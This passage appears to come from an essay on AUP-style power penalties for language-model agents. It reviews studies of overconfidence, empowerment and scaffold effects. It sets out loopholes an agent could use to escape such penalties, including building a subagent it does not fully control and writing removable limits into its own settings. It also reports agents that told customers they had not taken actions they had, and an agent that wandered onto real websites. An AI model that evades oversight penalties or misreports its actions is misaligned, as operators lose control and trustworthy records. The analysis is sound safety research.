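Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, though not every model took part in all three. In the first, they asked each model to estimate its probability of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks without trying it, and separately had the model attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two apart, except within the Claude family.

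The second experiment offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them, and they ran 512 series. Models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted, yet all kept predicting success more than half the time. Some still learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, the ideal rate, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

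In the third, ten models worked through 499 software repair tasks with up to 70 tool calls per task, and gave a new estimate after every call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 harder repair tasks. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy made its estimates before the attempt, when it could read the code but not run it; at three points during the attempt; or afterwards, when it could see the proposed repair. The table gives the average estimates before and after the attempt.

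| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% |

Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before the attempt, which is an example of the ceiling. If a model's estimate is 99% on nearly every task, connecting a tool can raise it by at most one point.

A model's estimates can be far too high on average and still rank tasks correctly. Kaddour and colleagues measured the ranking by how often a task that succeeded had received a higher estimate than one that failed, where guessing would give 50%. Before the attempt, the figures were 62%, 53% and 64%, in the order of the table. Afterwards they were 58%, 51% and 55%. The earlier estimates look better, which would help a penalty that needs estimates before the action, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be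 chance. The later figures also matter for retries, because a scaffold that uses the same model to pick out the successful attempt has a checker far less reliable than the perfect one the formula assumes.

In another test, they told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which lowered the estimates of all three models. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount on repairs that worked (11 points) as on repairs that failed (12 points), so most of its excess confidence was a uniform shift, which would cancel when one estimate is subtracted from another. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on working repairs and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. This suggests that some of these two models' original error depended on the particular repair and would not cancel, although neither result was statistically significant.

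None of these experiments asked a model to estimate power. They asked about assigned tasks and compared one task with another, whereas AUP needs estimates for goals that nobody has assigned and compares two actions in the same situation. A model could be good at recognizing hard tasks and still be unable to estimate how much an administrator login would add to what it can do. Newer versions of the models in both studies may do better or worse.

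Barkan and colleagues found some support for asking a model for its probabilities. In the contract experiment, the models mostly accepted offers above some threshold of stated confidence and refused those below it, so their stated confidence predicted their choices well. But the experiment did not penalize the models for giving particular answers. If a developer trained a network on reward minus a penalty, and calculated the penalty from the network's own stated percentages, training would favour any weights that produced equal percentages for acting and for waiting. Turner and colleagues' learner did not have this incentive, because it updated each auxiliary value towards the reward for that auxiliary goal, whatever the effect on the penalty.

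### Comparing actions in the same situation

Li and colleagues come closer to the comparison AUP needs. Before building their estimator, they looked at points where an agent could continue with one of several tools. At 49% of these points, the tool the model preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative in the same context. If the model's errors had been equal for all the tools at a given point, the order would still have been correct. So if the model's preference reflects its estimate of success, this many reversals suggest large errors specific to particular actions.

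A model can rank two values in the wrong order and still produce the right penalty, because AUP uses the size of the gap between them and ignores its direction. An estimate of −0.2 in place of +0.2 would give the same penalty. But a model that often gets the direction wrong is unlikely to get the size right.

Part of the difficulty is a lack of data. Li and colleagues point out that a log records the outcome of the tool call the agent made, but not the value of the alternatives. The problem is worse for AUP because one of its two numbers is always the value of doing nothing, which a working agent rarely does.

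Li and colleagues filled the gap with pairs of alternatives from three sources. They matched logged runs that had reached similar situations and then diverged, built a simulator from a graph of which tools tend to follow which, and had a language model generate continuations of a task after each of two choices. An estimator trained on these pairs improved tool choice and task success on three benchmarks, so a model can learn at least some action-specific values. The same approach might work for pairs of an action and a no-op, but it would still depend on what the sources contain. A tool absent from the logs is also missing from the simulator's graph, and the generated continuations can include the scheduler only if the language model can infer that it exists.

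### Penalties computed from beliefs

AUP in its original form assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, adapts it for an assistant that doesn't. The aim is *corrigibility*, meaning that the assistant lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi gives the assistant five separate scores, with weights that make the safety scores outweigh ordinary task reward. One of the five is a penalty on impact:

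belief-based penalty = (1/k) × Σᵢ |average of uᵢ under b − average of uᵢ under b′|

Here b is the set of probabilities the assistant assigns to possible states of the world, given what it has observed, and b′ is the set it predicts after its action and the human's response. Each of the k auxiliary utilities uᵢ gives a state a score between 0 and 1. The no-op leaves the world as it was, so the formula compares the predicted future with the present.

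Unlike a Q-value, a utility uᵢ scores the state itself. One of Nayebi's example utilities is 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't. For the penalty to track power, the designer has to choose utilities that measure what the system could do from a given state. In the expense example, u could be the chance that the system would succeed in moving the money if it tried.

Under this formula, the penalty for saving the login depends on how likely the assistant thinks the scheduler is. If it assigns no probability to any such program, the average of u is 0.30 before and after saving, and the penalty is 0. If it gives a 10% chance to a scheduler that passes logins on, the average after saving is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.35, so the penalty is 0.05, a tenth of the full effect. A prompt that warned the assistant about unseen software might raise the penalty further, but the assistant's beliefs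 would still limit what the penalty can include.

Nayebi proves that the chance of a safety violation stays small if the learned versions of the five scores are close enough to the true ones and the assistant plans well enough. For hidden effects this guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The true impact score is itself defined by b and b′, so if the assistant's probabilities leave out the scheduler, the true score for saving the login is zero, and a learned score of zero contains no error. The assistant could satisfy the impact condition perfectly while the system's power more than doubled. (Agents that the assistant starts come under a separate rule, which has them inherit the same five scores.)

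For current language models, Nayebi proposes measuring impact as a distance in *latent space*, the numerical representation that a network builds internally as it processes text. This takes a single pass through the network and needs no explicit list of states. But a representation can change a great deal for reasons unrelated to power, so the distance may measure the wrong things. Nayebi states that such distances work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the paper's main text includes no experiment to support this. Nayebi writes that extending them to tool-using agents that run for hours "will require richer datasets and adaptive curricula". The extension to programming and robot control, where there are too many possible actions to list, is also described as work in progress. An agent that processes a batch of receipts uses tools and could easily pass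 4,000 tokens, so it falls outside the range that Nayebi claims.

### Tests on tool-using models

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published test of an AUP penalty calculated from a tool-using language model's own value estimates. Turner's experiments used only gridworlds and the Game of Life environments. The closest later work is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which applied a penalty with AUP's form to agents built on language models. The penalty is still a sum of absolute differences between an action and a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing, but it compares scores from outside overseers instead of Q-values. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a simple rule or anything else that returns a number, and it might score an action for safety or for staying within the task's scope. One of their reasons for the change was that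 the original method requires computing the ideal Q-values for every auxiliary goal.

Overman and Bayati also apply the penalty at a different point, when the agent chooses an action, and leave its training unchanged. At each step the agent proposes several actions and rates them. The system subtracts λ times the penalty from each rating and carries out the action with the highest score. After each step it raises λ if something undesirable happened and lowers λ slightly if nothing did, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at a target the user chose.

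They tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a collection of software repair tasks, where weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. They also used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that records ethical violations. In both, the violation rate was close to the target, and in the games the agent kept most of its reward while committing far fewer violations. These results are good evidence that a penalty of AUP's form can restrain a language-model agent. But the overseers' scores need not measure what the agent could go on to achieve, so the results are not evidence about attainable utility. They also don't show whether a network could supply the scores for itself.

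The saved login would be a hard case for this method too. If none of the overseers has information about the scheduler, they may all score saving the login the same as doing nothing, which makes the penalty zero for any λ. Adjusting λ also depends on someone noticing the bad outcome. If a new instance moves the money a day later, the system may be unable to trace the loss to the step that caused it.

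## How much a scaffold changes what fixed weights can do

The figures in the saved login and ten retries examples were made up, but researchers have also measured what real scaffolds add to fixed weights. Most of them measured scores on assigned tasks, which is not the same as measuring power. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, which Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, comes closest to measuring power directly. It estimates effective empowerment, the number of bits of information that an agent's actual choices provide about later states.

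### Estimating empowerment from text

In a small grid, a program can count how often each action led to each later state and calculate the information from the counts. Counting fails with text because the same state can be worded in many ways. "The agent is in the top-left corner" and "top left is where the agent stands" describe the same position, but the program would count them as two states.

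Song and colleagues replace the counts with a trained comparison, which they call EELMA. It works from logs of an agent's runs:

1. Take an observation from a log, the action the agent chose next, and an observation from a random number of steps later.
2. Use a language model trained to represent text as lists of numbers, so that different wordings of one state end up close together.
3. Train two scoring functions to pick out the true later observation from a batch that also contains later observations from other runs. One function receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the action.
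4. Subtract the first function's score from the second's, and average the result over the logs.

Write o for the current observation, a for the action and o* for the later observation. With enough training, the scores approach these values:

score without the action ≈ log [P(o* | o) / P(o*)]

score with the action ≈ log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o*)]

Subtracting the scores removes P(o*), the overall probability of the later observation, and leaves log [P(o* | o, a) / P(o* | o)]. The average of that quantity is the effective empowerment. The result is only approximate because each score contains an error that training may not remove. An estimate can therefore be negative, even though true effective empowerment cannot.

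The agent's goals and rewards play no part in the calculation. Training the scoring functions took about four hours on one graphics processor.

Song and colleagues checked the method on two puzzles small enough for counting to work. GPT-4o-mini played on a five-by-five grid with boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves four disks between three rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Across the states of each puzzle, EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Empowerment was very low for an agent walled in by fixed boxes and highest for one that could push the boxes away.

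The check was less reassuring when a small model reworded the observations. Song and colleagues report that EELMA's typical error on the reworded Tower of Hanoi was 0.127 bits, compared with 0.438 for counting. Yet their appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits for that puzzle, against a true average of 0.295. The average is therefore off by 0.27 bits, which is inconsistent with the smaller typical error unless the two calculations weight the states differently. On the reworded grid, the average estimate was close, at 0.155 bits against a true 0.134. The poor Tower of Hanoi result matters for real agents because web pages and tool outputs vary in wording much as these descriptions did.

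They also asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate empowerment, giving it a definition and statistics on what had happened in each state. Its estimates were 10 to 25 times too high. This is relevant to any penalty that relies on a network's stated estimates, but the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 instead of bits, which may account for part of the excess.

### Changing the prompt, the memory and the model

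Song and colleagues changed one part of the agent at a time. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. When they let the agent see its last three responses instead of none, effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

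Neither change affected the weights or the moves the puzzle allowed. A measure that assumes a perfect player, such as POWER or empowerment in its original sense, would therefore have stayed the same. Effective empowerment fell almost to zero in the grid because, without written reasoning, the agent's choices barely affected where things ended up.

Changing the weights also mattered, though less predictably. Among the Qwen2.5 models (3 to 72 billion parameters), larger ones had more effective empowerment. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 showed no such pattern.

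They then tested agents on WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out errands. GPT-4o had the highest estimate on all four sites, from 0.46 bits on a shop's administration pages to 0.71 on a copy of Reddit. On three of the sites, models with higher estimates also tended to earn more reward. Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation between estimate and reward was only 0.39, although simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

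These experiments used old models, the newest being OpenAI's o3 from 2025, and puzzles much smaller than the work agents do in 2026. The results show that a prompt or a few lines of memory can change effective empowerment a great deal, but the sizes of the changes probably don't carry over to current systems.

### The login experiment

One of the WebArena tests is similar to the case of the expense agent and its administrator login. WebArena normally logs agents in automatically. Song and colleagues switched this off for the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. They describe that page as hidden, but their prompt template gives its address, so the agent did not have to discover it.

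| Agent | Runs | Runs in which it logged in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one step of memory | 182 | 137 |
| GPT-4o without memory | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with one step of memory | 182 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same weights and differ only in the scaffold. Without memory, GPT-4o had probably lost the password by the time it reached the login form. With only twenty runs, the true success rate without memory could be as high as about 14%, but that is still far below 75%. The third row shows that access to the administration pages depended on the stronger model as well as the memory.

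EELMA assigned more empowerment to typing a valid username or password (0.268 bits) than an invalid one (−0.094 bits, best read as roughly zero), averaged within each run and then across runs. For passwords alone, the averages were 0.154 and −0.112 bits. For usernames, the difference was not statistically significant. The agents typed an invalid username only 22 times, and a correct username gives no access without its password. Neither WebArena's rewards nor any label marked logging in as important, so the estimator detected the gain in access only from what the agent did next.

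### Errors and detours that look like power

The estimator also gave high scores to some very weak agents. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, which tests agents on handling customer-service requests by calling tools. In the airline part, the models completed 28% to 34% of the tasks, and the estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. In the retail part, they completed only 3% to 7%, and the smaller models got higher estimates. These models had made many different invalid tool calls, each with its own error message. Knowing the call made it easier to predict the message, which raised the estimate even though nothing in the shop's records had changed. Counting only changes to those records as outcomes would remove this error.

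A second case is harder to classify. In 43 of its 106 runs on the Reddit copy, Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as inflated because these detours did not help with the assigned tasks, which makes sense if the aim is to measure general ability. A power penalty, however, should count the detours, because the agent reached things that nobody meant it to reach.

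No one can trust a high estimate without first separating the two cases, and the number alone is not enough to do that. Song and colleagues also point out that the measure misses an agent's influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions.

### Comparisons with current models

Studies with newer models vary much more of the scaffold, but they measure how many tasks the agent completes. One of the largest differences comes from GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and working through several steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds. The first was a plain loop that alternated between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third wrote a plan and then carried it out.

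On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a difference of 28 points. These figures exclude runs that stopped because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, and counting those runs as wrong reduces the difference to 14 points. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds, so 28 is the right figure only if the lost runs would have gone as well as the others. The plain loop also had different tools. It had a full browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. This makes it harder to compare loop designs, but it matters less here because tools are part of the scaffold.

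Results from programming look quite different. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that an agent's results vary between identical runs, and that earlier comparisons had not checked whether switching scaffolds changes results more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repairs.

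On the 45 hardest tasks, running the same agent again changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 36 and 38 of these tasks in every scaffold. On 445 easier tasks, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

There were exceptions in both directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, probably because some of the model's responses hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, and the lead appeared in both runs, but the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

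The scaffold had its largest effect on the number of tokens used. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while with Claude Opus 5.5 the difference was 8%. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold that sends fewer tokens per step can still use more in total if the model takes more steps, as happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

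In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a scaffold helped. They started from mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time, using Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the models. They tested on ProgramBench, where the agent must write a whole program from scratch to match an existing one.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max, points | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points |
|---|---|---|
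| Dedicated tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Compression of the earlier conversation | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents for general software work lowered both models' scores, so extra instances do not always make a system more capable. Compression saved more than half of the prompt tokens but removed details that the agent needed later. These results and the GPT-4o login suggest that what the scaffold keeps in the network's input can matter more than how many parts it has.

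With all the components, the small scaffold came close to two full commercial-scale ones. On ProgramBench with Qwen3.7-Max, mini-SWE-agent scored 42.88, the small scaffold with every component scored 50.25, OpenCode scored 51.68 and Claude Code scored 52.33. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were 45.14, 51.35, 52.48 and 52.76, in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen components can account for much of what a complex scaffold adds.

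### Why the studies disagree about stronger models

Many people expected scaffolds to matter less as models improved, because a better model should need less help. Starace registered that prediction before collecting data. The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs that the fault stopped.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
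| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Within the Claude family, the prediction held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. Hu and colleagues found a similar split between tasks when they compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode. On software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 points with the strongest. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode.

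The retry formula shows how one scaffold can produce both trends. With ten independent attempts and a perfect checker, as before, the scaffold adds this much to a model's chance p of succeeding on a single attempt:

gain = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − p

A weak model with p = 0.01 gains about 9 percentage points, a middling one with p = 0.23 gains about 70, the maximum, and a strong one with p = 0.9 gains 10. Better models would therefore gain more in a study of models between 0.01 and 0.23, but less in a study of models between 0.23 and 0.9. Real scaffolds do much more than retry, but they too add little to a model that can't use the help or hardly needs it.

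This explains much of the disagreement. In the plain loop, Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 56% of the harder GAIA questions but already answered 83% of the easier ones, which left a scaffold little to add. On the SWE-bench Pro repairs, Hu and colleagues found that OpenCode did little for DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate DeepSeek models more, and added only 0.6 points to the strongest.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, met the same problem with models small enough for a home computer, from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. They ran five scaffolds on eighteen tasks and concluded that they could not tell from four model sizes whether the scaffold's effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. One scaffold that hardly worked with any of the models made the effect seem to grow, while tasks that the best scaffolds always completed made it seem to shrink. With models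 this small, the scaffold often determined whether the agent produced any of the required files. In 69% of runs with mini-SWE-agent it produced none, compared with 6% with Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built themselves.

Training is another likely cause. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models heavily on software repairs, which would leave a scaffold less to add on those tasks. Models can also come to depend on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on logs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Starace found a clear advantage for the planner, actor and rater only among the Claude models, so how a company trains its models may matter more than how strong they are.

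Some of the apparent trends may also be chance. On Hu and colleagues' 300 repair tasks, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 18 tasks with the weakest Qwen model to 8 with the strongest. If repeating a run changed 13% of outcomes, as it did on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, about 39 results would differ each time. Most of these changes would cancel out, but a shift of ten tasks between two such comparisons would not be surprising. However, the lead shrank gradually over five models, so chance is a less convincing explanation than it would be if only two had been tested.

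For a power penalty, the variation in a scaffold's contribution between models matters more than the direction of the trend. A designer cannot measure the bare model once and add a standard allowance for OpenCode, because OpenCode lowered one model's score by 8 to 9 points and raised another's by 14. A standard allowance for memory would fail for the same reason. With one step of memory, GPT-4o could reach the administration pages, but GPT-4o-mini still could not.

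### From task scores to power

Liu and Han found only small differences between three scaffolds that gave every model almost the same access, so their results do not show that scaffolds have little effect on power. A command line can already read, edit and run any file in the test environment, so the extra tools in Claude Code and OpenCode mostly make those actions more convenient. The agents also worked offline. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair from GitHub in 71% of their trials, and Liu and Han discarded those runs.

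The definitions of empowerment and POWER imply that switching among the three scaffolds should change both quantities little, while connecting any of the scaffolds to the internet should change them a lot. No one has calculated either quantity for these agents, but the inference is fairly safe because an internet connection makes possible outcomes that no arrangement of file tools can produce. A power penalty has to count such differences, although a benchmark designer removes them to make the comparison fair.

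A scaffold can also change an agent's score without changing what actions the agent can take. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) had four models handle customer requests at a simulated bank and checked whether their actions followed the bank's rules. The five scaffolds differed in how they supplied the rules and the customer's history, and in whether a second copy of the model reviewed each action. The bank's software never blocked a forbidden action, so every agent without a reviewer could do the same damage. The share of cases handled correctly varied between scaffolds by 11.5 points for one model and 1.9 for another, though this difference between the models fell just short of statistical significance.

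The reviewer cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases. Because the reviewer could stop an action before it took effect, it reduced what the agent could do as well as what the agent chose to do. Some errors persisted in every scaffold, particularly errors in counting days, such as whether a customer was still within the 14 days allowed for withdrawing from a loan. Huyut also found that in 26% of violations the agent took an action and then told the customer it had not. Anyone estimating power from an agent's records would need the log of executed actions, since many of them would not be apparent from the conversation alone.

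Song and colleagues link scores to power by adapting an earlier proof that effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward. The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over the possible states, every state stays reachable and the agent tends to choose actions that serve its goal. Under those conditions, high empowerment implies a reasonable average score, but the reverse does not follow. No benchmark spreads its tasks evenly over everything an agent could bring about. Even a perfect score on software repair tasks, for example, would not show what an agent would do with a payroll login.

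Even differences in token use matter somewhat for power if the unit being assessed is a group of instances working within a budget. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. The two systems are about equally capable by pass rate, with Claude Code slightly ahead over two runs, at 41 of 90 tasks against 36. But an operator with a fixed budget could solve roughly three times as many tasks with OpenCode, or keep about three times as many instances running.

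## When the penalized agent builds another agent

An agent can start more instances, just as its operator can, and a power penalty may give it a reason to. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued this in a 2020 post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. A *subagent* is a separate agent that the penalized agent builds or starts. Armstrong used a small grid world to show that the penalized agent can build one without incurring a penalty under AUP, even if the subagent then becomes very powerful. His agent is an idealized planner, not a language model, so applying the argument to scaffolds requires a further inference.

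### The robot and the teleporters

A robot stands in a very long corridor with a blue button at the far end. It can move one square at a time, including diagonally, and can handle anything in the eight squares around it. It earns 1 point when a robot stands on the blue button. Along the top wall, every three squares, there is an alcove one or two squares deep with a glowing square at the back. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which is what becoming very powerful means in this world.

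The designer wants the robot to reach the blue button without gaining that power, and so gives it one auxiliary goal, worth Ω points if the robot is ever on a red button. The red button does nothing, and no path leads to it, so the robot can get there only by teleporting. If the nearest teleporter is k moves away, the robot needs k turns to reach it and one more to teleport. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by the discount factor γ, so:

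attainable utility for the red button = Ω × γᵏ⁺¹

Suppose γ is 0.9, Ω is 100 and the nearest teleporter is two moves away. The table gives the penalty for each move, compared with doing nothing. (AUP's Q-values would multiply every figure by γ once more, which makes no difference to the argument.)

| The robot's choice | Moves to a teleporter afterwards | Attainable utility | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
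| Do nothing | 2 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Step closer | 1 | 81 | 8.1 |
| Step away | 3 | 65.61 | 7.29 |
| Step that keeps the distance | 2 | 72.9 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the penalty for a single step towards a teleporter is about eight times the blue button's reward. So the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from a teleporter. The penalty seems to work, but this depends on the layout. Armstrong notes that if the only teleporters were at the two ends of the corridor, a large Ω would stop the robot from moving towards the blue button at all.

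### Building the subagent

Suppose the parts for a second robot are lying nearby, and the first robot assembles them on a square beside its path. While it builds, it remains two moves from a teleporter, and going there itself is still the fastest way to the red button. Its attainable utility is 72.9 whether it fits another part or waits, so no building step incurs a penalty.

Once the subagent is running, the first robot does nothing from then on. AUP compares each action with the no-op, so when the robot chooses the no-op, the penalty is always zero. Meanwhile, the subagent walks to the glowing square, gains the power to teleport and jumps to the blue button. The first robot gets its point because the reward doesn't depend on which robot stands on the button.

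The subagent needs three turns to do this, so the robot does better by building it whenever walking would take over three turns longer than building the subagent. Suppose walking takes 40 turns and building the subagent takes 10. A point earned after 40 turns is worth 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015. With the subagent, the robot earns the point after 13 turns, when it is worth about 0.25, or 17 times as much. Neither plan incurs a penalty.

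Armstrong also considers the case where something prevents the first robot from standing still forever. If the penalty covers only gains in power, the subagent can take the first robot apart. If the penalty also covers losses, the subagent can first commit to taking the robot to the red button if it ever asks, and then take it apart. If asking takes one turn and the trip takes two, the button is still three turns away and the attainable utility is still 72.9, even though the robot has been dismantled and will never ask.

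### Whose power the formula counts

The loophole exists because AUP measures what one agent could attain. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, calls such measures *indexical* because they cover the agent's own states and actions but not the subagent's. When the subagent reaches the glowing square, it is one turn from the red button, and the first robot's penalty so far is zero. If either robot could earn the auxiliary reward and the designer measured what the pair could attain, the figure would be 90, 17.1 higher than at the start.

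Giving the subagent the same objective does not solve the problem. Armstrong points out that even if the subagent's objective is an exact copy of the first robot's, including the penalty, that penalty still applies to the first robot's power. The subagent then only has to keep the first robot's prospects steady, which is easy when the first robot cooperates. Penalizing each new agent for its own power would be a different remedy.

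The trick also requires the first robot to give up some control of the subagent. In a later version of the grid, the red button gives the reward whichever robot presses it. If the subagent obeyed shouted orders there, the first robot might get the button pressed fastest by shouting, and its attainable utility would then include what the subagent could do. Armstrong concludes that an agent can escape the penalty only through a subagent that it doesn't fully control.

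The robot has to fix the subagent's program early, because a half-finished machine that could still run any program is a source of power for its builder. Armstrong describes one program that would work in general. On its first turn, the subagent checks whether its builder has started to pursue an auxiliary goal. If so, it takes itself apart, and otherwise it acts freely. The Q-value for an auxiliary goal is calculated as if the builder will pursue that goal from the next step on. In that case the subagent would take itself apart at once, so building it has the same Q-value as doing nothing. But the builder never actually pursues the auxiliary goal, so the subagent survives.

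Armstrong acknowledged that the building stage was the part of his argument most open to criticism. In the grid world he could show that no step incurred a penalty. For richer worlds he relied on the lack of any proof that building without a penalty was impossible, and on the ingenuity of a very capable agent. However, building a subagent can be worthwhile even with some penalty, as long as it offers the agent a better balance of benefit and penalty than the other useful things it could do.

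### Turner's revised penalty

In February 2020 Turner proposed a new version of AUP that he thought should rule out tricks like this. In his view, the problem was that an agent's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal can fail to track its power. If the auxiliary goal is survival, for example, an agent could build a machine that watches it and intervenes if it ever starts to pursue survival. The agent could then gain a great deal of power without raising its measured ability to survive.

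Turner's answer was to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power because power helps with its task, so a penalty on becoming better at the task removes the motive. A subagent that kept the agent's prospects down to avoid the penalty would also be keeping down the very thing the agent wants. He made three other changes. The penalty ignores reward received on the current step, so the agent can still collect points. It applies only to increases. And its scale is the amount the agent would lose by waiting for one step:

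revised penalty = λ × max(0, V after a − V after ∅) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

Here V and Q are values for the agent's own task, and λ is the weight as before. The original penalty nearly vanishes when an opportunity will still be available on the next step. The new scale prevents this because it divides the difference by a number that is also small in that case. In the off-switch gridworld, Turner reports that the original agent disables its switch when λ is 1 or less, and the revised agent only when λ is 0.125 or less.

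Armstrong replied that the revised penalty still disappears whenever the agent does nothing, so everything after the subagent's creation remains unpenalized. He also described a way to avoid the penalty during the building steps. The agent programs the subagent to hold it back for one turn before starting the task if the subagent is finished on schedule, and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. Either way one turn is lost, so continuing to build has the same value as pausing for a turn.

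A calculation from Turner's formula shows that the robot doesn't need this trick in the grid world. The robot could always walk to the teleporter and reach the blue button in three turns, so V is 0.729 from the outset. Stepping closer would raise V to 0.81, and the revised penalty for that step is about 1.1 times λ. With λ at 0.67, that is 0.74 points, enough to deter the robot. But fitting a part to the subagent and switching it on both leave V at 0.729, because the subagent also needs three turns. The robot incurs no penalty, waits, and gets its point after 13 turns as before. Using the robot's own task as the auxiliary goal therefore doesn't close the loophole here, because a perfect agent could already reach the power directly.

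Turner largely agreed with Armstrong's objection but didn't think it was fatal, since earlier problems that critics had called fatal to AUP had turned out to be fixable.

### Restrictions that an agent places on itself

Armstrong came to see the subagent as one example of a broader problem. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its attainable utility without changing what it intends to do.

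In July 2020 he illustrated this without a subagent, in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. A robot starts seven steps from a red button, which again serves only to measure power, and wants to reach a blue one. The direct path takes eight steps and passes within three steps of the red button. A detour of 46 steps stays between seven and thirty steps away from it. Both routes incur penalties because the distance to the red button keeps changing. Suppose the robot can, as a free action, block itself from moving south for a while. It then incurs one penalty for losing access to the red button and walks straight to the blue one without further penalty.

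If γ is 0.8, the penalties total about 0.60 on the direct path, 0.42 on the detour, and at most 0.21 with the block. The robot's plan never included going to the red button, so the block doesn't interfere with it. A commenter on the post observed that such behaviour can be desirable, since an agent might gain only the narrow ability it needs for its task instead of general power.

The expense agent could do something similar by writing a rule into its own settings before it asks for the administrator login. The rule would forbid using the login for any of the three auxiliary goals, which are renaming archive files, moving money between budgets and extending its session. The login would then no longer improve the agent's prospects on those goals, but the agent could still use it to approve the hotel bill. This would be harmless if the rule were permanent and the three goals covered everything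 that mattered. But a rule in an editable file is easy to remove, and a designer who estimated the Q-values assuming the rule would stay would get a penalty that is too small.

### Comparing with inaction

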